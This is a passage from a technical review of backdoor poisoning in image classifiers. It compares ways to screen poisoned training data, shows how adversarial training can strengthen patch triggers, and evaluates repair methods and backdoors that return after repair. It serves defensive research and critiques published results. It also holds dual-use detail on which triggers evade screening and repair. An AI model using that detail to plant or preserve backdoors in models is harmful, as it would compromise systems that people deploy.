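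Detection also depends on the quality of the search. On a dataset of molecules represented as graphs, a single gradient step caught 25% of the triggered inputs, while the iterative search caught all of them with a slightly lower false alarm rate. Rajabi and colleagues also tried training a backdoored model so that clean and triggered inputs would lie at similar distances. This lowered the detection rate but pushed clean accuracy below 50%, which is reassuring about attackers who control training. An attacker who only supplies data has the simpler option of using a fainter trigger.

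### Picking out the clean images instead

Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train a Backdoor-Robust Model on a Poisoned Dataset*, start from the overlap. Their method, AdvrBD, replaces a random patch of each training image with an adversarial pattern and measures how much the output probabilities change, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\sum_k p_k(x)\,\ln\frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(\hat x)}$$

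where $\hat x$ is the altered image. If the probabilities go from $(0.9,\,0.1)$ to $(0.5,\,0.5)$ the divergence is 0.37, and if they only go to $(0.88,\,0.12)$ it is 0.002. In networks with BadNets and Blended backdoors, most poisoned images had low values, but so did some clean ones. No cut-off could catch the poisoned images without also taking clean ones.

The images with the highest values, however, are nearly all clean. AdvrBD takes a few of these and trains the model to misclassify them while continuing to train it on the rest of the dataset. Repeating this destroys the model's accuracy on clean images but leaves the backdoor working. AdvrBD then runs the damaged model on the whole dataset, treating images it gets wrong as clean and images it still gets right as poisoned. Finally, it trains a new model on the clean group and can optionally use that model to relabel the other group.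 The method requires no trusted images or estimate of the poisoning rate.

With 5% of the data poisoned, these were the averages over five attacks:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, before → after | Attack success, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.1% → 85.1% | 88.4% → 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.6% → 59.0% | 88.4% → 0.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 38.8% → 37.9% | 98.8% → 0.0% |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 94.1% → 70.2% | 84.3% → 0.0% |

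Pu and colleagues describe the accuracy loss as negligible, which doesn't fit the 24-point drop on Imagenette. They attribute that drop to the dataset's small size (9,469 training images).

The attack success rates also look suspiciously low. For four of the five attacks on CIFAR-10, the rate was exactly 0.00%. A model with 85% accuracy misclassifies 15% of images, and if these errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 1.7% of images from other classes would be assigned to the target class even without a backdoor. The target class was cars, which networks often confuse with trucks. One possible explanation is that the damaged model assigns almost everything to the target class. It would then classify clean car images correctly, the sorting rule would count them as poisoned, and the new model would be trained on almost no cars. A model that never predicts one of the ten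 classes can still reach 90% accuracy, so the reported accuracies of 83% to 88% don't rule this out. An analyst who uses AdvrBD should check accuracy on each class separately.

The same paper includes a theorem that poisoned images resist perturbation, but it applies in the limit as the number of poisoned images approaches the number of clean ones. At a poisoning rate of 5%, all the evidence for this resistance is experimental.

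### Perturbing a poisoned image back to its true class

Su and colleagues found that the perturbation which pushes a poisoned image across the boundary also tends to restore its true class. On CIFAR-10, it did so for 90% to 96% of the poisoned images in each class, whereas perturbed clean images were spread evenly over the wrong classes. In one example, a trigger made the network classify a ship as "airplane", and the internal activations had a cosine similarity of 0.52 to those of the original ship. After the perturbation, the network output "ship" again and the similarity was 0.88.

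Only the trigger links such an image to the target class, and the image still contains everything that makes it look like a ship. Once the perturbation cancels the trigger's effect, the true class is naturally the next most likely prediction. The percentages cover all ten true classes, so they presumably pool models with different targets. In a single model, no image can "return" to the target class, because the search stops only when the image leaves that class. The effect was weaker in the transformers that Karayalçin and colleagues tested, perhaps because their PGD search ran for a fixed number of steps, whereas the search in BURN stops at the first new class it meets.

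BURN uses this to repair the model as well as the data:

1. Rank the training images by distance, and give the farthest 0.5% the class that each one reaches when perturbed.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the backdoored model on these relabelled images, and keep the original unchanged.
3. Score every training image again, combining its distance with how much the two models now disagree about it. Disagreement is a good sign of poisoning because fine-tuning changes the output mainly on triggered images.
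4. Relabel the highest-scoring images, treat the lowest-scoring ones as clean, fine-tune on both groups, and repeat for 20 rounds. The relabelled share rises to 1% and the clean share from 2.5% to 5%.

In a test on CIFAR-100, fine-tuning on 30 correctly relabelled images lowered the success rate of a Blended backdoor from 99.5% to 3.2% and that of a BadNets backdoor from 90.7% to 12.3%. With 50 images, the BadNets rate was 5.1%. Accuracy fell from 69.1% to 63.7% for the Blended model and from 65.4% to 61.3% for the BadNets model. Su and colleagues say 30 images are enough for complete removal, which seems overstated for BadNets.

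The fixed shares are a weakness. One per cent of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, so if the attacker poisoned only 50, relabelling 500 would give at least 450 clean images a wrong label. A clean-label attack creates a different problem, because its poisoned images already have the correct label. Relabelling them still breaks the link between trigger and target, but it also trains the model to misclassify some frogs.

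### Robust and fragile poisoned images

In *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2024) accept that screening will miss some triggers and rely on adversarial training to handle those. Their method first trains a network normally for 20 epochs on the whole dataset. It then perturbs every training image for five steps within an L-infinity limit of 2/255 and removes the images whose loss stays low. Finally, it trains a new network adversarially on the remaining images, with a limit of 8/255.

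An older family of defences removes images that the network learns fast. That worked on BadNets at a poisoning rate of 10%, but at 1% the losses of clean and poisoned images fell at similar speeds. The difference reappeared when Zhao and Wressnegger measured the loss after perturbation. They use a version of the loss that moves right and wrong predictions further apart, so the values form two clusters. The cut-off between them is the one that maximises

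$$q_0\,q_1\,(m_0-m_1)^2$$

where $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the shares of images on each side and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are their average losses. For the losses 0, 1, 1, 8, 9 and 9, cutting in the middle gives $0.5\times0.5\times8^2=16$, while cutting after the second value gives 8.7. The cut-off adapts to the data, so the analyst needn't guess the poisoning rate.

The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. The poisoning rate was 10%, except for the clean-label attack, which altered half of the target class.

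| Trigger | Images kept | Poisoned share of those kept | Success, ordinary training on kept images | Success, adversarial training on all images | Success, all three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 82.3% | 0.13% | 4.53% | 100% | 1.26% |
| Trojan patch | 77.0% | 0.06% | 1.56% | 100% | 1.44% |
| Clean-label patch | 84.8% | 0.00% | 0.63% | 99.97% | 0.59% |
| Input-dependent | 82.8% | 0.32% | 99.93% | 99.83% | 6.88% |
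| Blended | 90.0% | 10.04% | 99.95% | 3.37% | 2.59% |
| SSBA | 90.0% | 10.49% | 100% | 7.57% | 4.94% |
| WaNet | 86.3% | 11.52% | 98.60% | 3.61% | 3.31% |

Screening removed all but about 54 of the 5,000 images poisoned with BadNets, but it left about 4,500 of the 5,000 poisoned with Blended, no better than removing a tenth of the dataset at random. The perturbation raised the loss on the Blended images as much as on clean ones, because a faint pattern over the whole image favors the target class by a margin that small changes can overturn. A stricter cut-off wouldn't help, since these poisoned images lie in the same cluster as the clean ones, and any cut-off that removed them would also remove most of the dataset.

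The share of poisoned images that a screen catches can be a misleading measure of how well it works. With the input-dependent trigger, the screen caught more than 97% of the poisoned images, but the remaining 130 or so still gave the attack a success rate of 99.93% after ordinary training. Adversarial training on the same images reduced this to 6.88%.

These results seem to conflict with those of Su and colleagues, who separated Blended images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.93. Part of the difference probably comes from the measurement. A perturbation that moves every colour value by 2/255 has an L2 size of 0.43. If the distances in BURN are for normalised images, as their size suggests, then on the 0-to-1 scale the average CIFAR-10 distance is about 0.11 for clean images and 0.25 for Blended ones. A perturbation of 0.43 would change the model's predictions for both, so a test at that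 fixed limit can't separate them, but recording the distance can. The strength of the trigger also matters. Zhao and Wressnegger blended the trigger in at 10% opacity, whereas Pu and colleagues, who found most Blended images robust, used 20%.

### How adversarial training can strengthen a backdoor

Adversarial training on the unscreened dataset left four of the seven backdoors almost fully effective. *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (Weng, Lee and Wu, 2020) had reported that adversarial training could even turn a weak backdoor into a strong one.

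They used a deliberately simple clean-label attack. It puts a small sticker in the bottom-right corner of some images from the target class and doesn't add anything to make the sticker easier to learn. The sticker was 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 by 21 on ImageNet. They then trained one network normally and another with PGD, and repeated this with variations of the attack. The table gives attack success after ordinary and then after adversarial training:

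| Trigger | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker, 5% poisoned | 17.2% → 67.2% | 64.1% → 99.9% | 3.9% → 65.4% |
| Sticker, 1% poisoned | 8.4% → 52.6% | 15.2% → 88.9% | 0.6% → 20.8% |
| Smallest sticker (one pixel; 7 by 7 on ImageNet) | 12.2% → 57.0% | 31.1% → 69.8% | 3.7% → 18.2% |
| Sticker in a random corner | 4.6% → 59.9% | 31.4% → 95.1% | 3.4% → 63.5% |
| Watermark | 17.7% → 84.9% | 84.2% → 90.9% | 13.4% → 46.8% |
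| Blue channel removed in a small region | – | 33.5% → 72.4% | 1.1% → 16.4% |

(A single ImageNet class holds only about 0.1% of the images, so the percentages there must refer to the target class and not to the whole dataset.)

Their explanation uses the distinction between robust and non-robust features. In a clean-label attack, the network can learn the label from the ordinary content of the image instead of the trigger. Adversarial training makes faint textures useless because PGD can reverse them at every step, but PGD can't erase a sticker when it can change each pixel by at most 8/255. The network therefore depends more on the sticker, which is one of the few reliable clues left. Maps of which pixels influenced the prediction supported this explanation by showing that the adversarially trained network relied more on large, recognisable shapes.

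The account also explains the blue-channel trigger, even though people barely notice it. Setting a channel to zero often changes a value by much more than 8/255, so the trigger is as robust to PGD as a sticker. But the account doesn't explain why adding denoising layers to an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network raised the attack's success from 64.1% to 99.6%. The network's accuracy under PGD stayed at 0%, so something other than robustness made it easier to backdoor.

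The trade-off is also easiest to see with a weak attack. An attacker who relabels the images usually has a success rate close to 100% with ordinary training, so adversarial training can barely raise it.

Weng and colleagues also warn that adversarial training defeats two methods that use activations to find poisoned images. For one method, on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate, the share of removed images that were poisoned dropped from 100% to 48%. However, they poisoned the ordinarily trained network with relabelled images and the adversarially trained one with clean-label images, so either change could have caused the drop. The same problem applies to their finding that Neural Cleanse reconstructs complicated triggers better from the adversarially trained network.

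### Which perturbations stop which triggers

*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) showed that the trade-off depends on the kind and size of the perturbations used in training. With L-infinity limits, the success rate of a clean-label BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 rose as the limit grew and was still 100% at 12/255, but it fell to nearly zero at 16/255. At that limit, the network's clean accuracy had dropped to about 70%, so this isn't a practical way to remove a patch backdoor.

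Spatial adversarial training worked much better on patches. It moves pixels by small amounts, rather than changing their values, in whatever way raises the loss most, and this distorts the patch. The network kept 84.2% accuracy and the BadNets success rate fell to 3.0%. Against Blended triggers, spatial training left the success rate at about 80%, while L-infinity training with a limit of only 4/255 lowered it from 98.5% to 4.6%, with 87.2% accuracy. The WaNet attack failed under every kind of adversarial training tested.

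Searching for the worst perturbation is necessary because random changes do far less. At about the same clean accuracy as in those two runs, random pixel movements left BadNets at 45% and random noise left Blended at 57%.

Since the analyst doesn't know the trigger, Gao and colleagues combined spatial perturbations with L-infinity ones limited to 2/255. The combination reduced the average success rate of seven attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.2% to 2.4%, and no attack stayed above 5.5%. On CIFAR-100 the average fell from 97.9% to 5.5%, though one Blended trigger still succeeded 22.9% of the time. The combination also greatly reduced accuracy, from 94.4% to 81.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.9% to 56.2% on CIFAR-100.

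They also tried to design poisoned data that would survive adversarial training, but failed. This is weak evidence of safety, because the same attack reached at most 49% against ordinary training, and they tested it against L-infinity training but not against the combination.

Zhao and Wressnegger also found that a backdoor's survival depends on the type of trigger. As they raised the L-infinity limit, the Blended and WaNet backdoors began to weaken at 2/255 and were gone by 8/255, while patch backdoors survived. Their BadNets network had a 100% attack success rate and 46% accuracy under PGD, which made it about as robust as a network trained on clean data. With a patch trigger, then, a model can be both robust and backdoored without any extra effort by the attacker, although Fares and Nandakumar had concluded that an attacker can't make such a model.

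A trigger's appearance only roughly predicts how adversarial training will affect it. The watermark used by Weng and colleagues became more effective under adversarial training with a perturbation limit of 8/255, while the Blended pattern used by Gao and colleagues almost stopped working at half that limit. The most likely reason is that the patterns differ in contrast. Adversarial training makes a pattern less useful for predicting the label if PGD can cancel it within the limit, and more useful if the pattern is too strong to cancel.

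### Choosing between the two

Adversarial training with a small L-infinity limit is a poor first response to a suspect dataset. It helps if the trigger is faint, but it does nothing against a patch trigger on relabelled images and can make a clean-label patch much more effective. It is much safer after screening, which removes most of the strong triggers that adversarial training would reinforce. All three stages together kept attack success below 7% for every attack that Zhao and Wressnegger tried at their standard poisoning rates on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet.

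Training a robust model on the screened data lowers accuracy by about ten points on CIFAR-10, eight on traffic signs and fifteen on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with ordinary training on the same data. Someone who needs a robust model would lose most of that accuracy anyway. Others could train normally after screening, but they would be relying on the trigger being a patch. Recording distances as BURN does, instead of testing at one fixed limit, should catch more of the fainter triggers, although SSBA would still be a problem.

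Screening the training data more strictly can backfire. Zhao and Wressnegger tested another defence's split of CIFAR-10 data poisoned with a Blended trigger. The split kept only the 32% of images that looked safest, of which 0.44% were poisoned. A network adversarially trained on those images had 45.7% accuracy and an attack success rate of 11.2%. When they instead kept 95.6% of the images, of which 7.8% were poisoned, accuracy was 82.4% and the attack success rate was 6.0%.

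Even the combined method performs worse under very heavy poisoning. When 20% of the images carried a WaNet trigger, accuracy fell to 72.2% and attack success was 14.3%. WaNet also adds two randomly distorted images with correct labels for every poisoned one, so the attacker had altered 60% of the dataset.

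## Removing a backdoor and checking that it is gone

An analyst who lacks the training data, and so can't screen it and retrain, can still repair a finished model by fine-tuning it. This means training the model a little longer, usually on a few thousand clean images or fewer. If the analyst knew the trigger, they could add it to those images, keep the correct labels and train the model to ignore it. They rarely know the trigger, so most of the repair methods below use adversarial perturbations in its place.

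### Repair as a min-max problem

These methods solve versions of one problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[L_\theta(x_i,y_i)+\beta\max_{\delta_i\in\Delta}L_\theta(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $L_\theta$ is the loss with those weights, and the $x_i$ are clean images with correct labels $y_i$. $\Delta$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and $\beta$ sets how much the perturbed images count. The inner max searches for perturbations that the model misclassifies, and the outer min adjusts the weights until the model classifies both the clean and the perturbed images correctly. This is adversarial training that starts from the suspect model and uses only clean images, so no poisoned labels reinforce the trigger.

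The tilted classifier with weights $(1,10)$ shows why fine-tuning on clean images alone may not remove a backdoor. The second coordinate of every clean input is 0, and the gradient for the second weight is proportional to that coordinate, so fine-tuning on clean inputs leaves the weight at 10 and the backdoor in place. Adding the perturbation $(0,-0.3)$ to the input $(2,0)$ changes its score from 2 to $-1$ and makes the gradient nonzero. With the usual loss, one step of size 1 on this perturbed input lowers the second weight from 10 to about 9.8, and further steps keep reducing the tilt.

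A repair of this kind works only if the inner search finds perturbations that act through the backdoor. If it finds perturbations that reach a wrong class some other way, training on them makes the model a little more robust but may not touch the backdoor. The methods steer the search in different ways:

| Method | What the search changes | One change for all images? | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
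| Progressive Backdoor Erasing | Pixels | No | Any wrong class |
| I-BAU | Pixels | Yes | Any wrong class |
| Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU) | Pixels | No | A wrong class on which the suspect and repaired models agree |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) and BAN | Neurons | Yes | High loss on clean images |
| Latent-space repair | Activations before the final layer | Yes | The shortest shift into one class |

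### Perturbing pixels

Progressive Backdoor Erasing, by Mu and colleagues, uses the simplest search, which runs untargeted PGD on each image separately. It relies on their finding that, in a backdoored network, the perturbed images produce activations much like those of images with the trigger. The analyst fine-tunes the model on the perturbed images with their correct labels, which should weaken the backdoor, and then on the unmodified images, which restores accuracy. One pass is enough if the analyst has a trusted clean dataset.

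The method can also run without trusted images if the analyst has the poisoned training set. The analyst repairs the model as well as possible using a random sample of that set, then uses the repaired model to pick out clean images from the full set. This selection relies on clean images getting similar predictions from an infected model and a clean one. The selected images replace the sample, and the cycle repeats. The first round is the riskiest because its sample has not been filtered. If 10% of the data are poisoned, a sample of 2,500 images contains about 250 with the trigger and the attacker's label, so fine-tuning on it partly teaches the model the backdoor again.

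Mu and colleagues reported in 2022 that this method erased the backdoors planted by five attacks without an obvious loss of accuracy. This result is hard to reconcile with the later finding that untargeted PGD on some backdoored ResNet-18 networks hardly ever moves inputs to the target class. Small perturbations also can't imitate a white patch. In those cases the method amounts to ordinary adversarial training on mostly clean data, and any success would have to come from the clean labels.

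I-BAU, which Zeng and colleagues published in 2022, searches for one perturbation that raises the loss on all the clean images. This is closer to what a fixed trigger does than a separate perturbation for each image would be. Unlike Neural Cleanse, I-BAU doesn't need a separate search for every class.

The best shared perturbation changes whenever the weights change, and a simple repair ignores this by holding the perturbation fixed during each update. Write $H(\delta,\theta)$ for the average loss on the perturbed images and $\delta^*(\theta)$ for the perturbation that maximises it. I-BAU follows the full derivative, called a hypergradient:

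$$\nabla_\theta H+\Big(\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta H,\qquad \frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta}=-\big(\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H\big)^{-1}\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}H$$

The simple repair uses the term $\nabla_\theta H$, and the other term corrects for how the perturbation changes with the weights. The formula on the right comes from the implicit function theorem, so people call the result an implicit hypergradient.

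The correction matters because real searches stop early. If the search reached an exact maximum inside the limit, $\nabla_\delta H$ would be 0 and the correction would vanish. Take $H=\theta\delta-\delta^2/2$ with $\theta=1$. The best perturbation is $\delta=\theta=1$, where the loss is $\theta^2/2$, so the correct gradient with respect to $\theta$ is 1. If the search stops at $\delta=0.5$, the simple repair uses a gradient of 0.5. The correction adds $1\times0.5$, bringing the total to exactly 1. In a real network, where the loss isn't quadratic, the correction is only approximate.

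SAU, from 2023, compares the model under repair with a frozen copy of the suspect model. It looks for perturbations that push both models into the same wrong class, as a triggered image does if the repair hasn't yet removed the backdoor. Suppose a perturbed image of a cat makes both models output "truck". SAU trains the repaired model until it outputs "cat", or at least something other than "truck". If the suspect model outputs "truck" and the repaired model outputs "frog", the example isn't shared and matters less. The two models are identical at the start, so every adversarial example is shared, and SAU becomes selective only as the models diverge.

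### Perturbing neurons

Other methods perturb the network instead of the images. A backdoor usually depends on neurons that are inactive on clean images and active on triggered ones, and a small change to such a neuron can switch on the backdoor without any trigger.

Suppose a neuron receives a weighted input of 6 from a clean image, adds a constant of $-6.5$ and outputs 0 whenever the sum is negative. It outputs 0 on clean images, but a trigger that adds 3 to the input makes it output 2.5. If an analyst makes the weights 30% larger and moves the constant 30% closer to zero, the neuron's output on a clean image becomes $7.8-4.55=3.25$, which is more than the trigger produced. If each unit of output adds 4 points to the target class's score, this perturbation raises that score by 13 points on every clean image. The analyst can do this without knowing what the trigger looks like.

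ANP, which Wu and Wang published in 2021, searches for the neuron perturbations that raise the loss most. It gives each neuron a multiplier between 0 and 1 and adjusts the multipliers so that the loss stays low both with and without the perturbations. It then prunes, or removes, the neurons whose multipliers fall below a cut-off. BAN, from 2024, uses the same kind of perturbations but fine-tunes the weights instead of pruning neurons. FT-SAM, from 2023, perturbs individual weights. Before each fine-tuning step, it moves all the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, then uses the gradient from that point for the step.

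### Reconstructing the trigger's effect

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, which Iwahana and colleagues published in November 2025, tries to recover the backdoor direction without triggered images. This is the method described earlier that compares how far the activations must shift to reach each class. It uses the activations just before the final layer, and a single shift $s_k$ has to send every clean image to class $k$:

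$$\min_{s_k}\tfrac12\|s_k\|_2^2\quad\text{such that}\quad (w_k-w_j)\cdot\big(a(x_i)+s_k\big)\ge0\ \text{ for all images } i \text{ and classes } j\ne k$$

Here $a(x_i)$ is the list of activations for image $x_i$, and $w_k$ holds the final layer's weights for class $k$. Since only one linear layer remains, a standard solver can find the exact answer, whereas PGD may get stuck.

Suppose there are two classes, $j$ and $k$, with $w_k-w_j=(3,4)$, and class $j$ leads class $k$ by 2, 5 and 10 points on three images. Any shift that overturns the lead of 10 also overturns the smaller ones. The shortest such shift is $(1.2,\,1.6)$, which has length 2. In general, only the largest lead of each rival class matters, so 2,500 CIFAR-10 images give 9 conditions instead of 22,500. However, one unusual image can determine the length of the shift.

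A solution is guaranteed if there are fewer rival classes than activations and the differences between the class weights are linearly independent. A ResNet-18 has 512 activations at this point, so the guarantee can cover Tiny-ImageNet's 200 classes but not ImageNet's 1,000.

On backdoored CIFAR-10 models, the standard score for the length of the target's shift was between $-2.35$ and $-2.92$, while the lowest score in a clean model was $-1.48$. The method identified the correct class in all 18 combinations of attack and dataset. However, its threshold was $-2$ for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs but $-3.5$ for Tiny-ImageNet, and the comparison includes only one clean model per dataset.

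The repair then adds the target class's shift to each image's activations and fine-tunes the model to still classify the image correctly. An analyst who isn't sure of the target can use a random class's shift at every step instead. When Iwahana and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, attack success averaged 4.7% instead of 2.4%, and accuracy was 90.6% instead of 92.2%. The difference in accuracy was larger on Tiny-ImageNet, at 53.8% instead of 58.9%.

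### How well the repairs work

Iwahana and colleagues also ran older methods on the same models. Each model had a backdoor from one of six attacks at a poisoning rate of 10%, and each method could use a set of clean images 5% the size of the training set. The table gives accuracy on clean images and then attack success with the planted trigger, both averaged over the six attacks. Fine-Pruning, an early method from 2018, removes neurons that are inactive on clean images and then fine-tunes the model.

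| Repair | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Traffic signs, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% / 99.7% | 92.2% / 99.5% | 94.2% / 99.0% |
| Fine-Pruning | 93.5% / 19.6% | 91.4% / 13.6% | 94.8% / 65.4% |
| ANP | 89.9% / 49.3% | 33.8% / 25.0% | 84.2% / 59.4% |
| FT-SAM | 92.9% / 2.0% | 90.3% / 6.5% | 94.6% / 34.1% |
| SAU | 90.0% / 1.1% | 88.2% / 2.6% | 92.9% / 0.1% |
| Latent-space repair | 92.2% / 2.4% | 89.4% / 1.7% | 93.9% / 2.4% |

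The latent-space repair gives the most consistent results here, but it isn't always the best method. Iwahana and colleagues write that it beats every other method on both measures on the ResNet-50, but FT-SAM and Fine-Pruning kept more accuracy there. On the ResNet-18, FT-SAM did better on both measures for CIFAR-10, and SAU removed more of the backdoors from the traffic-sign models. The latent-space repair leads most clearly on Tiny-ImageNet, where it lowered average attack success from 99.8% to 0.4%, while accuracy fell from 62.2% to 58.9%.

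Averages hide large differences between the results in this table. On CIFAR-10, ANP cut attack success to below 3% for BadNets, WaNet and input-dependent triggers but left it above 90% for the other three attacks. When ANP was applied to the ResNet-50, the model lost most of its accuracy. Both failures probably come from the pruning cut-off, which removes too few neurons in the CIFAR-10 network and too many in the ResNet-50. FT-SAM reduced the attack success of BadNets to 2.8% on CIFAR-10 but left it at 100% on traffic signs.

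The comparison also favours the new method somewhat, because FT-SAM and SAU ran with a public benchmark's settings, while Iwahana and colleagues chose $\beta$ for each dataset after looking at attack success. They raised it to 2 on traffic signs because smaller values left some backdoors working. An analyst who doesn't know the trigger can't tune a repair this way.

More clean data didn't always help. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, attack success after the latent-space repair was 3.5% with 1% of the training set, 10.9% with 5% and 14.2% with 10%. On traffic signs, using only 1% lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 70.2%, while attack success was 0.00% for all six attacks. As with AdvrBD, a model this inaccurate may reach 0.00% only because it has stopped predicting the target class.

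For I-BAU, recent figures come from Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences that also re-tested some of the methods. (Gorka Abad led both this review and the 2026 work on alternative triggers.) They included NAD, which fine-tunes the suspect so that its internal activity resembles that of a clean "teacher" network. These are averages on CIFAR-100 over several attacks and architectures:

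| Poisoning rate | I-BAU: accuracy / attack success | NAD: accuracy / attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (clean model) | 39.6% / 0.6% | 68.3% / 0.6% |
| 0.5% | 39.4% / 24.6% | 65.1% / 32.0% |
| 1% | 40.2% / 24.6% | 64.5% / 33.2% |
| 5% | 38.6% / 25.9% | 61.8% / 20.5% |
| 20% | 38.2% / 26.2% | 62.1% / 25.0% |

I-BAU left accuracy near 40% on both clean and backdoored models, so the repair itself caused almost all of the damage. NAD reduced accuracy much less. It also cut the success rate of simple triggers to 1% or less, so harder attacks, such as the clean-label attack Narcissus, must account for most of the average success rate that remained after NAD. On ImageNet, both methods severely reduced accuracy for every architecture.

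Abad, Krček and colleagues ran every method with its default settings and acknowledge that tuning might have improved some of them. This is a fair test of what an analyst would get by running the downloaded code unchanged, but not of how well I-BAU could perform if an expert tuned it.

### Alternative triggers after a repair

All these figures measure the trigger that the researchers planted. Abad and colleagues asked whether something else could still activate the backdoor. They repaired ResNet-18 networks trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 data and attacked the results with their feature-guided search, which rewards both the target class and movement along the backdoor direction. BAN used 5% of the training data for 10 epochs. The table gives the success of the original trigger, then of the alternative ones:

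| Backdoor | After BAN | After NAD |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% / 80.9% | 8.9% / 63.4% |
| Blended | 9.4% / 87.5% | 7.9% / 79.1% |
| WaNet | 8.6% / 82.0% | 10.4% / 68.1% |
| Input-dependent | 21.1% / 74.2% | 10.4% / 85.0% |

A rate near 10% for the original trigger is no higher than in a clean model, so by the usual standard seven of the eight repairs succeeded completely. The researchers conclude, however, that the repairs stopped the original trigger from working but did not remove the backdoor.

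That conclusion requires running the same search on never-poisoned models as a control, which their targeted PGD tests also lacked. If the search also reached class 0 in 80% of attempts on those models, the table would show only that the repaired networks have adversarial examples, as nearly all networks do. The control rate seems likely to be high, since the decision boundary lies so close to most images even in a clean network. Reaching one chosen class is harder than reaching any other class, but the search had 200 steps.

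The size of the perturbations is also unclear. Abad and colleagues give a limit of 32/255 for the feature-guided attack in their main text and 8/255 in the appendix, and don't specify which applies to the repaired models. We expect a targeted search to succeed on almost any ordinarily trained network at 32/255, so the results would be more interesting if the limit was 8/255.

In these tests, NAD's teacher was a network trained on the whole unpoisoned dataset. An analyst who had such a teacher could use it instead of the suspect network, so the results are weak evidence of how well NAD repairs a network when unpoisoned data is scarce.

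Another experiment in the same paper points towards ordinary vulnerability. Abad and colleagues generated alternative triggers, fine-tuned the model on them with the correct labels for 5 epochs, and then searched again with a limit of 8/255. The column on the left gives the success of plain targeted PGD before this repair, with the same limit:

| Backdoor (CIFAR-10, ResNet-18) | Targeted PGD before | Perturbations used in the repair, afterwards | New search afterwards |
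|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.2% | 97.7% | 97.2% |
| Blended | 97.0% | 95.7% | 95.1% |
| WaNet | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Input-dependent | 22.3% | 17.8% | 10.4% |

They explain the high rates by saying that the search explores a whole region of the activation space, so suppressing one alternative trigger leaves others. But for three of the backdoors, the repair didn't suppress even the kind of perturbation used in its training. It computed those perturbations once, on the unrepaired model, and added them to only about a tenth of the images. A few epochs of such training would make any network only slightly more robust. The min-max objective avoids relying on fixed perturbations by repeating the search as the weights change.

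Abad and colleagues treat the input-dependent backdoor as a partial exception because its rate was near chance after the repair. But targeted PGD had reached only 22.3% before the repair, so the repair had little to remove.

A better control would apply the same repair to a never-poisoned network and run the same search with the same limit. Such a network has no backdoor direction, so plain targeted PGD would have to replace the guided attack. This is reasonable because plain PGD had succeeded at least as often on the backdoored networks. An even easier check, which needs no other network, is to aim the search at each of the repaired model's ten classes in turn. If class 0 is reachable from 81% of images and the other classes from about 80%, the backdoor doesn't explain the result for class 0. If the other classes are reachable from only 30%, some of the backdoor remains.

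The alternative triggers in these tests are also different for every image, and only an attacker with the model's weights could compute them. An attacker with that much access could use ordinary adversarial examples against any network. An alternative trigger would be as useful as a planted one if it were also universal, meaning that the same trigger worked across images. Abad and colleagues leave universal alternative triggers to future work and say that these would be the strongest evidence for their view.

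### Backdoors that come back

There is better evidence that a low success rate can hide a surviving backdoor, and it uses the original trigger. Iwahana and colleagues tried removing the neurons that their reconstructed shift identified, and then fine-tuning the pruned model on clean images to recover its accuracy. These are the success rates of the planted trigger at each stage:

| Model | Before repair | After pruning | After fine-tuning on clean images |
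|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, BadNets | 100% | 0.3% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 100% | 37.7% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, Trojan patch | 100% | 69.9% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 99.6% | 37.0% | 20.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, BadNets | 100% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

After pruning, the BadNets model for traffic signs would have passed any test based on the planted trigger. Fine-tuning on only clean images then restored the backdoor almost completely. A network that had never seen the trigger wouldn't learn it from clean images, so the pruning must have disconnected the backdoor while leaving most of what the network had learned about the trigger in the remaining weights.

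The backdoor doesn't always return. The WaNet backdoor weakened further, and the one in the Tiny-ImageNet model stayed gone. The success rate after pruning doesn't indicate whether a backdoor will return, since it was close to zero both for the BadNets model that relapsed and for the one that didn't.

Min and colleagues reported in 2024 that repaired models with a low attack success rate can quickly relearn the backdoor when someone fine-tunes them on very few poisoned samples. This matters for anyone who publishes a repaired model, since people who download it will often fine-tune it on their own data.

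### A checking procedure

The review by Abad, Krček and colleagues shows how limited the usual tests of backdoor defences are. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% on ImageNet. Only 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows the defence, about 5% reported running time, and most didn't discuss what the defence does to a clean model. The five attacks most often used in the tests all date from 2021 or earlier.

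Their recommendations are for researchers who publish defences, but an analyst with one suspect model can adapt them:

1. Set aside clean images that the repair won't use, and record the suspect's accuracy on each class separately. Comparing these figures after the repair shows whether the model has stopped predicting the target class.
2. Apply the same repair, with the same settings, to a clean model of the same architecture. This gives the cost of the repair when there is nothing to remove, and a baseline for every later measurement.
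3. Train some practice models with known backdoors and repair them too. Variety matters more than number, so include a visible patch, a faint pattern, a distortion and a clean-label trigger, at both low and high poisoning rates. A method that copes with hard triggers can still fail on easy ones. One defence in the review left BadNets with a success rate of 93.8% on CIFAR-100.
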